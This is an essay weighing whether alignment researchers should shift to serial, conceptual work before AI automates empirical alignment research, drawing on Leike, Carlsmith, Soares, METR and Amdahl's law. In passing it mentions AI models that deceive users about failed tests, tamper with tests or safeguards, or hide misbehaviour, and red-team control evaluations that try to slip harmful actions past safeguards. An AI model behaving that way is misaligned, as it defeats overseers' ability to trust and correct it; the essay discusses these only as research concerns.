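# Should human alignment researchers move to serial, conceptual work before AI automates the rest?

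## Alignment research and the plan to automate it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably do what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train large language models instead of writing out the rules they use to answer questions. Developers choose a way to score a model's outputs, run many training steps that adjust its internal numbers to raise the score, and then find out how the resulting model behaves. The model can score very well and still have habits nobody wanted, and the more capable it is, the harder it is for people to notice those habits by reading its answers.

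Some researchers have planned for years to give much of alignment research to AI. By late 2026, AI systems contribute to most of the research in at least one leading company, and alignment researchers have to decide which parts of their work are still worth their time.

### What alignment researchers do

Alignment research includes activities that differ greatly in their daily work. Suppose a team wants a model to deceive people less. The team collects situations in which a false statement would make the model look better, such as when it has failed at a programming task and the user asks whether the tests passed. The team runs the model through a few thousand of these and counts how often its report contradicts the record. Then the team changes the training, perhaps by rewarding frank admissions of failure, and counts again. A lower count is progress, but the model may have learned honesty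 only for the sort of situation the team tests, so the team invents different situations and counts once more. Nearly all of this work is programming, gathering data and running experiments.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. A researcher might record the activations while the model processes true and false statements, then search for a pattern that appears only with the true ones. Such a pattern might track something trivial, such as sentence length, so the researcher strengthens or deletes it mid-computation and checks whether the model's answers change as predicted. People hope this work will let them check a model without relying on its self-reports.

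Defining what it means for a system to have a goal is a different kind of work, in which a researcher proposes a definition, looks for a case that breaks it, and repairs it. The definition matters because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals their developers did not choose. We could say that a system has a goal if it brings about the same outcome from many starting points, but then a river has the goal of reaching the sea. We could instead require that its behavior be predictable by assuming that it picks the best available means to some end. This is too easy to satisfy, because any behavior perfectly serves the end of behaving in exactly that way. A usable definition has to exclude such ends, perhaps by requiring that the goal be much simpler to state than the behavior it explains, but then the researcher has to define "simple". A proof can show what follows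 from a definition, but not that the definition captures what people were worried about.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), distinguishes between *empirical* and *conceptual* alignment research. Empirical research is work that people judge mainly by experiments on AI systems, as with the deception tests and most interpretability. Conceptual research, which Carlsmith compares to philosophy and futurism, is work that neither experiment nor formal proof can settle, so people have to judge it by thinking the argument through. A single project often contains some of each. For example, a team has to decide what deception is before it can count deceptive answers.

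### A minimum viable product for alignment

In start-ups, a minimum viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to alignment in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He argued that people might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment, but that they don't need to. They could build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems, and let each generation help align the next.

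In Leike's view, such a system doesn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it works faster and can try many things in parallel. It doesn't need access to the open internet, and it can even withhold some of what it knows, as long as its output is helpful some of the time. He also thought that judging a research idea is often easier than coming up with one, so people could sample a hundred or even a million ideas from a model and keep the best. In 2022, alignment research had more promising projects than people to pursue them. An automated researcher would let an organization make progress by buying more computing power.

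The plan depends on people being able to recognize good proposals, possibly with help from AI that they trust. If they can, Leike argued, existing methods might be enough to train the system. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they rate highly. If people can't recognize good proposals, they also couldn't tell which proposals from human researchers to adopt. This argument has force, but the two cases differ somewhat because an automated researcher could produce proposals much faster than anyone can read them.

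The main drawback, which Leike himself named, is that a system able to take over empirical alignment research could probably take over machine-learning research in general, since the daily work is mostly the same. It might then speed up the building of more capable AI more than it speeds up alignment. Leike answered that machine-learning research would very likely be automated anyway. OpenAI took up the plan in 2023 with a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Leike explained in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team aimed to solve alignment for AI far more capable than people within four years, by first building a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and then having it work on the rest. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, after both leaders had left, but the plan survived.

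Carlsmith defines the MVP more strictly than Leike, who required a system that accelerates alignment research. Carlsmith means AI that safely performs *all* the cognitive tasks of alignment research, at or above the level of top human experts. Those tasks include conceptual work, so an AI that ran every deception experiment flawlessly but had nothing useful to say about what a goal is would meet Leike's definition but not Carlsmith's.

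His case for aiming at an alignment MVP compares that path with one on which people work out unaided how to build an aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond people in ability. Building the MVP is no harder than building the superintelligence, so if people could manage the superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP and use its help for the rest. The MVP path is therefore open whenever the humans-only path is, and it may also be open when people could build the MVP but get no further unaided. Carlsmith also thinks the MVP path is faster, although he allows that one can dispute how much easier the MVP would be to build.

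Speed matters to him because capable AI can help both to build more capable AI and to make AI safe, and these two feedback loops are in a race. If the first runs on fast machine labor while the second depends on scarce, slow human labor, people will run out of time unless the alignment problem is easy or developers hold back. He is most hopeful about automating empirical research, and he would then use the automated empirical researchers to develop the methods needed to automate conceptual research. He also considers that no amount of top-human-level research may be enough. In that case, the options he sees are never building superintelligence or looking for ways to enhance human researchers, such as running a detailed emulation of a human brain on a computer. Even then, automated research might supply the evidence that the problem is that hard.

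Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from *handoff*, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that automated research is safe and sound. An AI could match the best experts at every research task while its safety still depended on people who supervise and evaluate it. In principle, that could remain true of an AI well above human level. Supervision need not slow everything down, since people could let the research run, examine results as they arrive, and step in only where they find a problem. How much to involve them is a practical choice in which a developer weighs some extra safety against falling behind its competitors.

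### How far automation has come by late 2026

AI research and development includes work on both capabilities and safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. The paper uses "automation" for anything from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI researchers that carry out every stage. It reports the clearest gains in programming and notes that existing benchmarks provide much less evidence about how well AI chooses what to work on.

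The most direct figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on the same figures, gives the starting point as 1% in March, which would make the rise steeper, if anything. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the measured work, so people were still involved in the work it led.

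Anthropic also gathered some evidence on judgment by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how all this affects the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that scores on a composite benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80%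 of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life."

The doubling is less certain than it looks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust.

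If the doubling is about right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger. Ajeya Cotra (2026) roughly estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Capability growth depends on two factors multiplied together, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the software. If both had been contributing equally and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, software must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Other plausible splits give a factor of about two and a half. Software progress depends on both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If it varies with the square root of each, and experimental computing power grows as before, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times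 the labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain guess is ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

The result is sensitive to its starting point. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 and equal contributions from software and computing power, the same arithmetic gives a little over three, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra compares the tenfold figure to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would help more than nine extra colleagues because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one.

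None of these numbers measures alignment research separately. Much empirical alignment work consists of the same programming and experiments, so it has probably benefited too, and Anthropic has run experiments with automated alignment researchers. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehavior. Progress also depends on how much computing power safety research gets. According to Anthropic's figures in the Reuters report, safety received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. Anthropic called those shares conservative because it classed work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. METR had planned to check the split, but Anthropic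 dropped that part of the exercise midway.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's curve and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The curve covers only a few months, so it is weak evidence for a specific date, but it does make it reasonable to plan for the possibility that the date is roughly right.

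### What should people do now?

AI may soon do some alignment work quickly and cheaply, and other alignment work later or less reliably. People disagree about where human researchers should put their effort in the meantime. One group says they should move now to slow conceptual work, because AI will take that over last. Others expect AI to do conceptual work soon as well, which would leave people who moved there with only a brief head start. Some doubt that theory begun today can produce results before they are needed, and would keep people on the safety of the systems companies are already building. Another group wants people to prepare and supervise the automated research. For example, a commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment* granted that doing a lot of alignment work is a good way to learn how to automate it, but still wanted researchers to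 spend a significant fraction of their time on the automation. Others would work to slow the development of more capable AI, so that alignment research of every kind has more time to succeed.

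## What makes research serial, parallel or hard to check

The advice to move to slow conceptual work rests on a guess about which work AI will take over last. Some people who make this guess point out that adding workers, human or AI, doesn't speed up theory much. Others point out that a theorist may need months to produce anything useful, or that it is hard to check whether the theorist is right. A project can have any one of these properties without the others, and AI affects each differently.

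### Dependence, task length and checking

Work is *serial* when each step needs the result of the step before, and *parallelizable* when it splits into parts that many workers can do at once. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to reason through a long chain. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

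They also define the distinction formally, using a circuit made of simple components in layers. All the components in a layer work at the same time, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. A problem is parallel if a circuit can solve it with the number of components per layer limited to some fixed power of the problem's size, and the number of layers limited to some fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Otherwise the problem is inherently serial. The definition concerns the hardest cases, so typical cases of a serial problem may still split well. A good approximate answer may also be quick to find even where an exact one isn't. Alignment research isn't defined nearly well enough to prove that a research direction is serial in this sense. When people call one serial, they mean that nobody currently knows how to split it.

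*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, an essay about which alignment work to give to automated researchers, applies the distinction to whole research directions. One of its parallel examples is AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are untrustworthy. A team can start a new control project without waiting for other teams or knowing much about their results. Its main serial example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agency and goals are. The essay argues that later work in this field has to wait for the solution to a central problem, which researchers don't understand well enough to divide.

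The length of the shortest useful task is separate from how easily the work can be done in parallel. Developers train models in simulated workplaces called environments. A hundred people could build a hundred of these at once, but each would still take a long time. Conversely, someone tuning a training method might need two hundred ten-minute trials in a row, each depending on the result of the last. Task length matters because AI systems become reliable at short tasks before long ones. An agenda that breaks into two-hour tasks will therefore get help from AI earlier than one whose smallest useful piece takes weeks, even if both could use a thousand workers equally well.

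METR's early *AI R&D Evaluation Report* showed this gap between short and long tasks. On a set of machine-learning research problems, AI agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts. But the humans made better use of extra time, narrowly beating the best agents when both had eight hours and scoring twice as high when both had 32 hours in total. Agents have improved greatly since then, so we can no longer use those time budgets to judge where people pull ahead.

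Finally, work is *checkable* if people can establish easily and reliably whether it succeeded. Being easy to measure isn't enough. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* calls research "epistemically cursed" when people don't know what they should be measuring, and its example is interpretability a few years ago. Researchers could use a new method to explain perhaps 40 to 60% of some model behavior, which looked impressive, but what people care about may only show up once a method explains 99% or more. Nobody was cheating and the measurements were correct, but they gave little indication of whether the field was making progress. The field changed course partly because other researchers pushed back.

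Automation could make this worse even if no AI system misbehaves. If AI speeds up experiments before it gets better at judging which experiments matter, a field with a poor measure of success will produce many more results that look good on that measure. Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, is an extreme case because it has no measure of success.

### Soares's toy model

The idea that time is scarce in alignment research owes much to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for theoretical work on alignment. In 2022, he answered researchers who justified making AI more capable by saying that their work helped alignment more than it advanced capabilities. He offered a deliberately simple model of what is wrong with that trade.

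Suppose aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in independent pieces that each take one person five years, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the right work half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four pieces of 25 years each, and within each piece, every year's work depends on the previous year's.

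The four long pieces can run side by side, but each takes at least 25 years. Forty people can finish the whole project in that time, with four working on the long pieces and the other 36 doing the 900 person-years of parallel work. With 4,000 people, the parallel work would finish much sooner, but the project would still take 25 years. The serial work therefore determines the finishing date, even though it is only a tenth of the total labor.

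Now suppose that advanced AI is 26 years away, which gives the researchers one year to spare. If a discovery brings advanced AI forward by two years, they have 24 years left, and all four long pieces will be a year short of completion when advanced AI arrives. In the model, this is fatal. Even if the same discovery completed all 900 years of parallel work, it wouldn't make up for the lost time, because the researchers were going to finish that work anyway.

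The verdict is so harsh partly because unfinished work has no value in the model. At 24 years, each long piece is 96% done, and a mostly finished theory might still make an AI system safer. The model also leaves out how advanced AI gets built. If that too requires long chains of dependent steps, then capability research that only gets through some of the parallel work may hardly bring advanced AI closer, and the trade does less harm than Soares supposed. He described his actual view as more complicated than the model, but he expected serial time to be a key resource. He also expected people to have only a handful of years left once early forms of human-level AI exist.

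### Why theory might be slow

The model matters only if some of the necessary work comes in long chains. Soares thought that alignment work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. If researchers had good tools for looking inside an AI, many of them could study the same one together. He expected long chains in work that depends on having the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals.

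His evidence is mostly historical. He doubted that anyone would have arrived at Einstein's general relativity, or at Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, unless a researcher could withdraw for several years and rebuild a large set of ideas. He also thought that fields such as mathematical analysis and quantum physics often advanced by first developing around slightly wrong concepts. Those concepts let people train a new generation with enough technical skill to see the problem clearly, some of whom were young enough to look for a different approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, they can't fit into five years, however many people join the field.

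These examples are suggestive, but Soares picked them because they fit his argument. Critics pointed out that both Einstein and Grothendieck got a great deal from collaborators. A fair test would start from a list of important discoveries, chosen without regard to how people made them, and count how many depended on a long chain of steps. People who discussed his argument asked for such a study.

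Another objection was that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be unusually serial. Engineering parallelizes much better, and governments have developed technologies much sooner in wartime by putting large numbers of people to work on them. A defender of Soares's position replied that the choice of examples was no accident, because alignment isn't yet an engineering problem. The defender argued that nobody knows even in principle how to align a highly capable system under realistic constraints, but that once somebody invents a framework for doing this, thousands of engineers could work in parallel on implementing and improving it.

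The two sides agree that engineering work can be divided among many people, but disagree about how closely alignment resembles engineering. The resemblance may depend on the system. With the language models of 2026, researchers can measure a fault, change the training and measure again, which looks much like engineering. Soares doubts that the same methods will carry over to systems far more capable than people. Both sides are also guessing which problems require long chains of serial work. Researchers may find out only by doing some of the parallel work first, since an experiment can show that a theoretical problem doesn't need solving.

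### Whether researchers stack

Soares later gave a second reason to think that extra people won't save much time. He said alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers doesn't let it finish in a quarter of the time. A newcomer who can lead research usually starts on a new approach. His examples included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programs, he argued, did little to speed each other up. He guessed that assistants and like-minded colleagues could make one such leader about twice as fast. He had tried several times to get leading researchers to pursue one direction together, and failed.

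This differs from the claim about long chains because it applies even to problems that could be split. Researchers might still not split them, because each has a different intuition about where to start. Soares thought this was a healthy way for a field to develop, but worrying for a field with a deadline. In another of his toy models, every leader's approach would succeed after exactly 30 years, so adding leaders wouldn't produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first one started.

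The result in this example depends mostly on the assumption that each approach takes a fixed 30 years. Suppose instead that each approach takes 30 years *on average* and has the same small chance of succeeding in any given month, however long it has been going. Then the expected wait until the first success among *n* independent approaches is 30/*n* years. With ten leaders it is three years, the same as if all ten had combined their efforts perfectly on a single project. Critics made this point against Soares, and it shows that adding people can speed up research even if they don't cooperate at all.

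However, an approach that is as likely to succeed in its first year as in its twentieth isn't accumulating anything, and Soares's concern is with work that does. A more plausible model includes a minimum. If every approach needs at least 20 years, followed by an unpredictable wait of ten years on average, then one leader takes 30 years on average, and the first of ten leaders to succeed takes 21. The extra leaders cut the average wait from ten years to one but don't shorten the 20-year minimum. Searching widely is therefore a good reply to the claim about stacking but a weak one to the claim about long chains.

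Alignment research efforts may also fail to build on one another partly because of habits that people could change. Journals in established sciences expect researchers to build on earlier work, whereas alignment researchers on online forums have often earned more attention for inventing their own terms. Even if two approaches never merge, work on one can help people pursuing the other a little, because newcomers can read about its dead ends instead of exploring them.

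### More copies and faster thinkers

AI can provide more workers, by running more copies of a model, and workers who think faster. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his version of this distinction. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts.

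A formula from computing shows how differently the two affect serial work. Take a job that one person could finish in one unit of time. Let *s* be the share of it that is serial, *N* the number of copies working on it, and *v* the speed of each copy relative to a human. Only one copy at a time can work on the serial share, so that takes *s*/*v*. All the copies can divide the rest between them, which takes (1 − *s*)/(*Nv*). The job is therefore faster than a single person by a factor of

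speed-up = 1 / ( *s*/*v* + (1 − *s*)/(*Nv*) ).

With *v* = 1 this is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. The table gives the results for a job that is one-fifth serial (*s* = 0.2).

| Copies (*N*) | Speed-up at human speed (*v* = 1) | Speed-up at ten times human speed (*v* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 48 |
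| Unlimited | 5 | 50 |

At human speed, the first ten copies give most of the benefit, and no number of copies can finish the job more than five times as fast as one person. A single worker who thinks ten times as fast as a person beats that limit, and combining that speed with more copies raises the limit to 50 times. Seriality therefore protects work from being overtaken by more copies but not by faster thinkers.

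Chip designers also have to choose between speeding up serial work and adding parallel capacity. In *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, Hill and Marty considered a program that is 1% serial, running on a chip with enough circuitry for 1,024 basic processors. If the designer builds all 1,024, the program runs at most 91 times as fast as on one basic processor. If the designer instead uses part of the circuitry for one much faster processor to handle the serial steps, the program runs at most 531 times as fast.

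Soares's first model also fits the formula if *s* is the longest single chain as a share of the total research. One person would need 1,000 years to do all the research, and enough people working in parallel would need 25, so *s* is 2.5%, even though 10% of the labor is serial. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore 40 times. Workers who think ten times as fast would finish the 25-year chain in two and a half years. That is within the handful of years Soares expected people to have after early human-level AI, provided that the AI could do the theoretical steps and people could rely on the results.

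Some evidence suggests that Amdahl's law describes teams of AI agents. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents programming jobs with twenty subtasks each. They assigned the subtasks in advance, so that the agents lost little time to coordination, and varied how many subtasks depended on others. When 18 of the 20 were independent, teams typically finished about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, somewhat less than the law allows. When 16 depended on each other, adding agents saved almost no time. This pattern matches the law's prediction, though the teams and jobs were small.

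Adding agents can even make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of teams under the same computing budget. On planning tasks in which each step constrains later ones, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70%. One kind of team did 9% better than one agent at finding things on the web, where agents can search in different places. The formula leaves out the work of coordinating agents, so its results are upper limits.

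How large *v* might become is much less certain. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* imagines a company whose AI researchers match the best human researcher, with 200,000 copies each working 50 times as fast as a person. Part of that speed comes from working around the clock. A commenter on the essay noted that, under a harsh estimate of the losses from dividing work, 50 times as many workers would be worth only a fivefold increase in speed. Most of the advantage would then come from the copies' speed. The 50 is an assumption, though. In the formula, *v* has to measure how fast a worker completes useful steps, and an agent that writes quickly doesn't necessarily complete them quickly. If it works ten times as fast as a careful person but needs ten attempts at a step the person gets right the first time, it saves no time on that step.

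The formula also treats every serial step as thinking, but researchers spend some of their time waiting. Economist Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that an experiment that trains a model contains computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let people run more experiments at once, but only something like faster chips can shorten each experiment. If half of the serial share in the table is this kind of waiting, thinkers ten times as fast shorten only the other half, and the limit drops from 50 to about nine.

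Researchers who choose theory because it is serial may therefore be less protected from AI than experimenters, if speed is the only consideration. A theorist's steps consist almost entirely of thinking, so a faster thinker can shorten nearly all of them. An experimenter's steps include training runs, which take just as long however fast the researcher thinks.

Human involvement also limits the gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, and treats the new decisions that only the person can make as the serial part of a job. If the serial fifth of the job in the table has to stay with a person, AI can't make the whole job more than five times as fast, no matter how fast the AI is or how many agents run. The paper's simulations follow from its assumption that these decisions need a person, so they don't measure how much of research does. More hopefully,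 the paper mentions that people could use agents to take on many more routine problems in the same time, instead of finishing one problem sooner.

None of these limits is permanent. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets more researchers work on a problem at once. Engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive have to test changes one at a time on the real production line, but an accurate simulator would let them test many at once. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum question prompted by Soares's argument, asked for something similar for alignment theory. One partial answer is *formalization*, which means turning a vague concern into a precise definition, question or test. A theorist still has to find the right statement of the problem first, but once it is precise enough to list the lemmas (intermediate results) that a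 solution would need, other people can try to prove several of them at once.

Trammell also doubts that many copies of one model can do what a varied group of people can, because the copies tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Soares describes fields that needed a new generation to escape old concepts, and in such a field a model that thinks ten times as fast within the old concepts might only get stuck sooner. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI research teams more varied than human ones, so this weakness may be temporary.

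### Six examples

How far work can be split into parallel parts is independent of how easily people can check it, and alignment research includes every combination of the two. The table leaves out task length, which can vary widely within each row. A *threat model* is an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

| Work | Can many workers share it? | Can people check it cheaply and reliably? |
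|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for deception in thousands of situations | Yes | Mostly, since a record shows what really happened |
| Adjusting a training method, with each trial guided by the last | Hardly | Yes, if the score measures what people care about |
| Proving a long theorem | Only in part, since later lemmas need earlier ones | Yes, with a proof checker |
| Explaining a model's internal workings, one behavior at a time | Yes | Only in part, since a good score can miss what matters |
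| Comparing rival threat models | Yes | No |
| Finding the right definition of a goal | Hardly | No |

Copies help most with work like the deception tests. Anthropic is trying to exploit this by running teams of automated alignment researchers in parallel on well-specified problems.

A long proof is at least partly serial, but it suits a fast AI well because a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. An AI that makes a mistake can find out at once and try something else, so it can work through hundreds of dependent steps without errors building up. Someone looking for the right definition of a goal has no such check. An early mistake may go unnoticed for years while other people build on it, so the lack of a check does more damage when the work is serial.

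Researchers can develop rival threat models in parallel. One group could work out how an AI might deceive its developers during training, while another studies how competition between companies might lead them to deploy an unsafe system. An AI company could assign a thousand agents to each. But it is hard to decide which threat deserves more attention, because the catastrophes haven't happened and there is no score for ranking the arguments. Running more agents would give people more arguments to read without making it easier to tell which are right.

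## The argument for moving to conceptual work now

In early 2024, Erik Jenner, then a PhD student in AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, published a short note doubting that it was the right time for his own research. He worked on interpretability and on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to notice when an AI produces an output for unusual reasons, as he explains in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. If a programming model's code passes every test, the model may have fixed the fault or tampered with the tests. The score is the same either way, so a detector has to look at what happened inside the network.

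Jenner thought that future AI could probably do a good part of this work, and that people might not strictly need the work done to use those early AI systems safely. If both were true, it would make sense to do the work later, when AI could speed it up a lot. The second condition matters because a company that needs an anomaly detector before it can safely use automated researchers can't wait for those researchers to build one.

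He thought people could do two better things now. One was to develop less speculative techniques for using the early systems safely. His example was the control evaluations of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in which a team tries to get harmful actions past a developer's safeguards, as a hostile AI might. The other was to take on work that gains little from early automation but will be important for aligning later systems. AI may soon be able to run control evaluations, but people need the results before they hand much work to AI. Theoretical work of the second kind may not be useful for years, but there is reason to start early because waiting doesn't much reduce the effort it takes.

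Jenner's ideal was work that is hard to automate safely but lets AI do much more once people have done it. For example, it may be hard to use AI to decide what counts as a good explanation of a network's behavior. Researchers have proposed testable definitions, such as causal scrubbing. A researcher using this method states which internal activations matter for some behavior, replaces the others with activations from different inputs, and checks whether the behavior persists. With the right definition, AI could safely search for good explanations, because a bad one would fail the test. But if the definition were slightly wrong, AI agents might find many explanations that pass the test and mislead people.

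This ideal excludes some work that AI can't do yet. An essay on the nature of agency, for example, might be very hard to automate but give nobody anything to build on. A definition that took one person two years could be worth far more than two years of labor if it gave thousands of AI agents a reliable test to work with. Jenner was tentative about all this because he thought conceptual work is hard to do without some experiments and didn't much trust his forecasts of what AI would automate.

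### Five premises

The full argument for moving to conceptual work now needs five premises:

1. AI automates checkable, parallelizable work first.
2. Conceptual work stays mostly human for long enough to matter.
3. Aligning very capable AI requires conceptual progress.
4. People working now can make some of that progress.
5. The parallelizable work can wait until AI is able to do it.

Carlsmith supports the claim that AI will automate empirical alignment work first, because he thinks people can evaluate it more easily than conceptual work. If he is wrong and AI improves at everything at about the same pace, no line of work gains much from an early start. Researchers would then have to choose on other grounds, such as which problem is most important.

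The claim is also vague because it combines two properties, being serial and being hard to check, that often don't occur together. It doesn't indicate whether AI will first take over long proofs, which are largely serial but checkable, or comparisons of threat models, which are hard to check but parallelizable. A researcher who chooses work only because it is serial might move to long proofs just as AI becomes very good at them.

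The case for moving now depends on whether conceptual work stays human for long enough to develop the theory. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, published in March 2026, Africa (2026) expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within a year, but thought it unlikely to replace human judgment about formalizations within 18 months. If AI did replace that judgment after 18 months, somebody who began conceptual work in December 2026 would have about nine months. That is very little time for theory, and AI might then repeat the work in a few weeks. But even once AI can write plausible theory, people will still have to do much of the thinking if nobody can tell whether the theory is sound.

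Researchers disagree more about whether alignment needs conceptual progress. Soares thinks people can't aim a highly capable AI at a chosen goal without better concepts, while Leike thought existing methods might be enough. If existing methods are enough, people who move to theory will spend the last years of useful human research on something nobody needs. But even a one-in-three chance that alignment requires new concepts could justify moving some researchers if very few people are working on such concepts.

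Even if the concepts are necessary, people may not find them in time. The work may require too many successive steps, as in Soares's toy model, where an unfinished theory is worth nothing. Researchers may also be too far from the systems that matter to know which concepts they need. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) responds to the worry about time by arguing that even partial human progress can help people direct AIs that later do the research.

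Finally, some empirical work can't safely wait. Companies already use AI agents for much of their research, and someone has to find out whether those agents deceive people or tamper with safeguards. If everyone who could test them moved to theory, companies would have to rely on automated researchers that nobody had tested properly. Jenner avoids this problem by treating techniques for using early systems safely as urgent, so he argues for postponing only the empirical work that people won't need until later.

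Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, and thought them independent, would give all five together about a 33% chance of being true. But staying with empirical work also rests on assumptions, and a large field can move some researchers to conceptual work without relying entirely on one forecast.

### Choosing when to do each kind of work

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), considered how the value of work depends on when people do it. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. People know less about a problem the further away it is, so early work may address the wrong risk or take the wrong approach to the right one. Others might also have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in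 2014 as it would be later. AI that can design and run experiments is an extreme example of a later tool.

Ord also gave reasons to start some work early. Changing direction helps more the sooner people do it, because it affects all the labor that follows. Some conceptual alignment research can set direction in this way, such as working out which threat models deserve attention. Research with a long chain of dependent steps also needs an early start, although he was least sure of this reason. Examples from business suggested to him that a couple of years' notice might be enough.

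Nearsightedness counts against early theory as well as early experiments. But Ord was writing about risks he expected to arise mostly 25 to 35 years later. A researcher who expects automation within a few years can see the problem more clearly than he could, and has much less time to wait until it becomes clearer.

His general advice was to move each type of labor to the time at which it has a *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than other workers would. Here the "workers" are the same people at two times, before and after AI can do much of their research.

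Suppose ten researchers have three years before automation and two years after it, or 30 researcher-years before and 20 after. Their problem requires 100 units of empirical work and 60 of conceptual work, where one unit is what a researcher can do in a year without AI. After automation, AI multiplies each researcher's empirical output by 50 and their conceptual output by 2.

If the researchers do empirical work first, they complete 30 units of it before automation. The remaining 70 units then take 70/50 = 1.4 researcher-years, but all 60 units of conceptual work also remain, and those take 60/2 = 30 researcher-years. They need 31.4 researcher-years in total and have 20, so they fail.

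If researchers do conceptual work first, they complete 30 of its 60 units before automation. Afterward, the remaining 30 units take 15 researcher-years and all 100 units of empirical work take two, for a total of 17. They finish with three researcher-years to spare.

AI makes the researchers better at both kinds of work, but it helps far more with empirical work. For each unit of conceptual work they do, they give up one unit of empirical work before automation and 25 afterwards. A year of early conceptual work saves six months of later labor, while a year of early empirical work saves about a week.

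The table shows how many researcher-years of work remain after automation for different amounts of AI help with conceptual work. The researchers have 20 researcher-years in every case.

| AI multiplies conceptual output by | Left after empirical work first | Left after conceptual work first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 61.4 | 32 |
| 2 | 31.4 | 17 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

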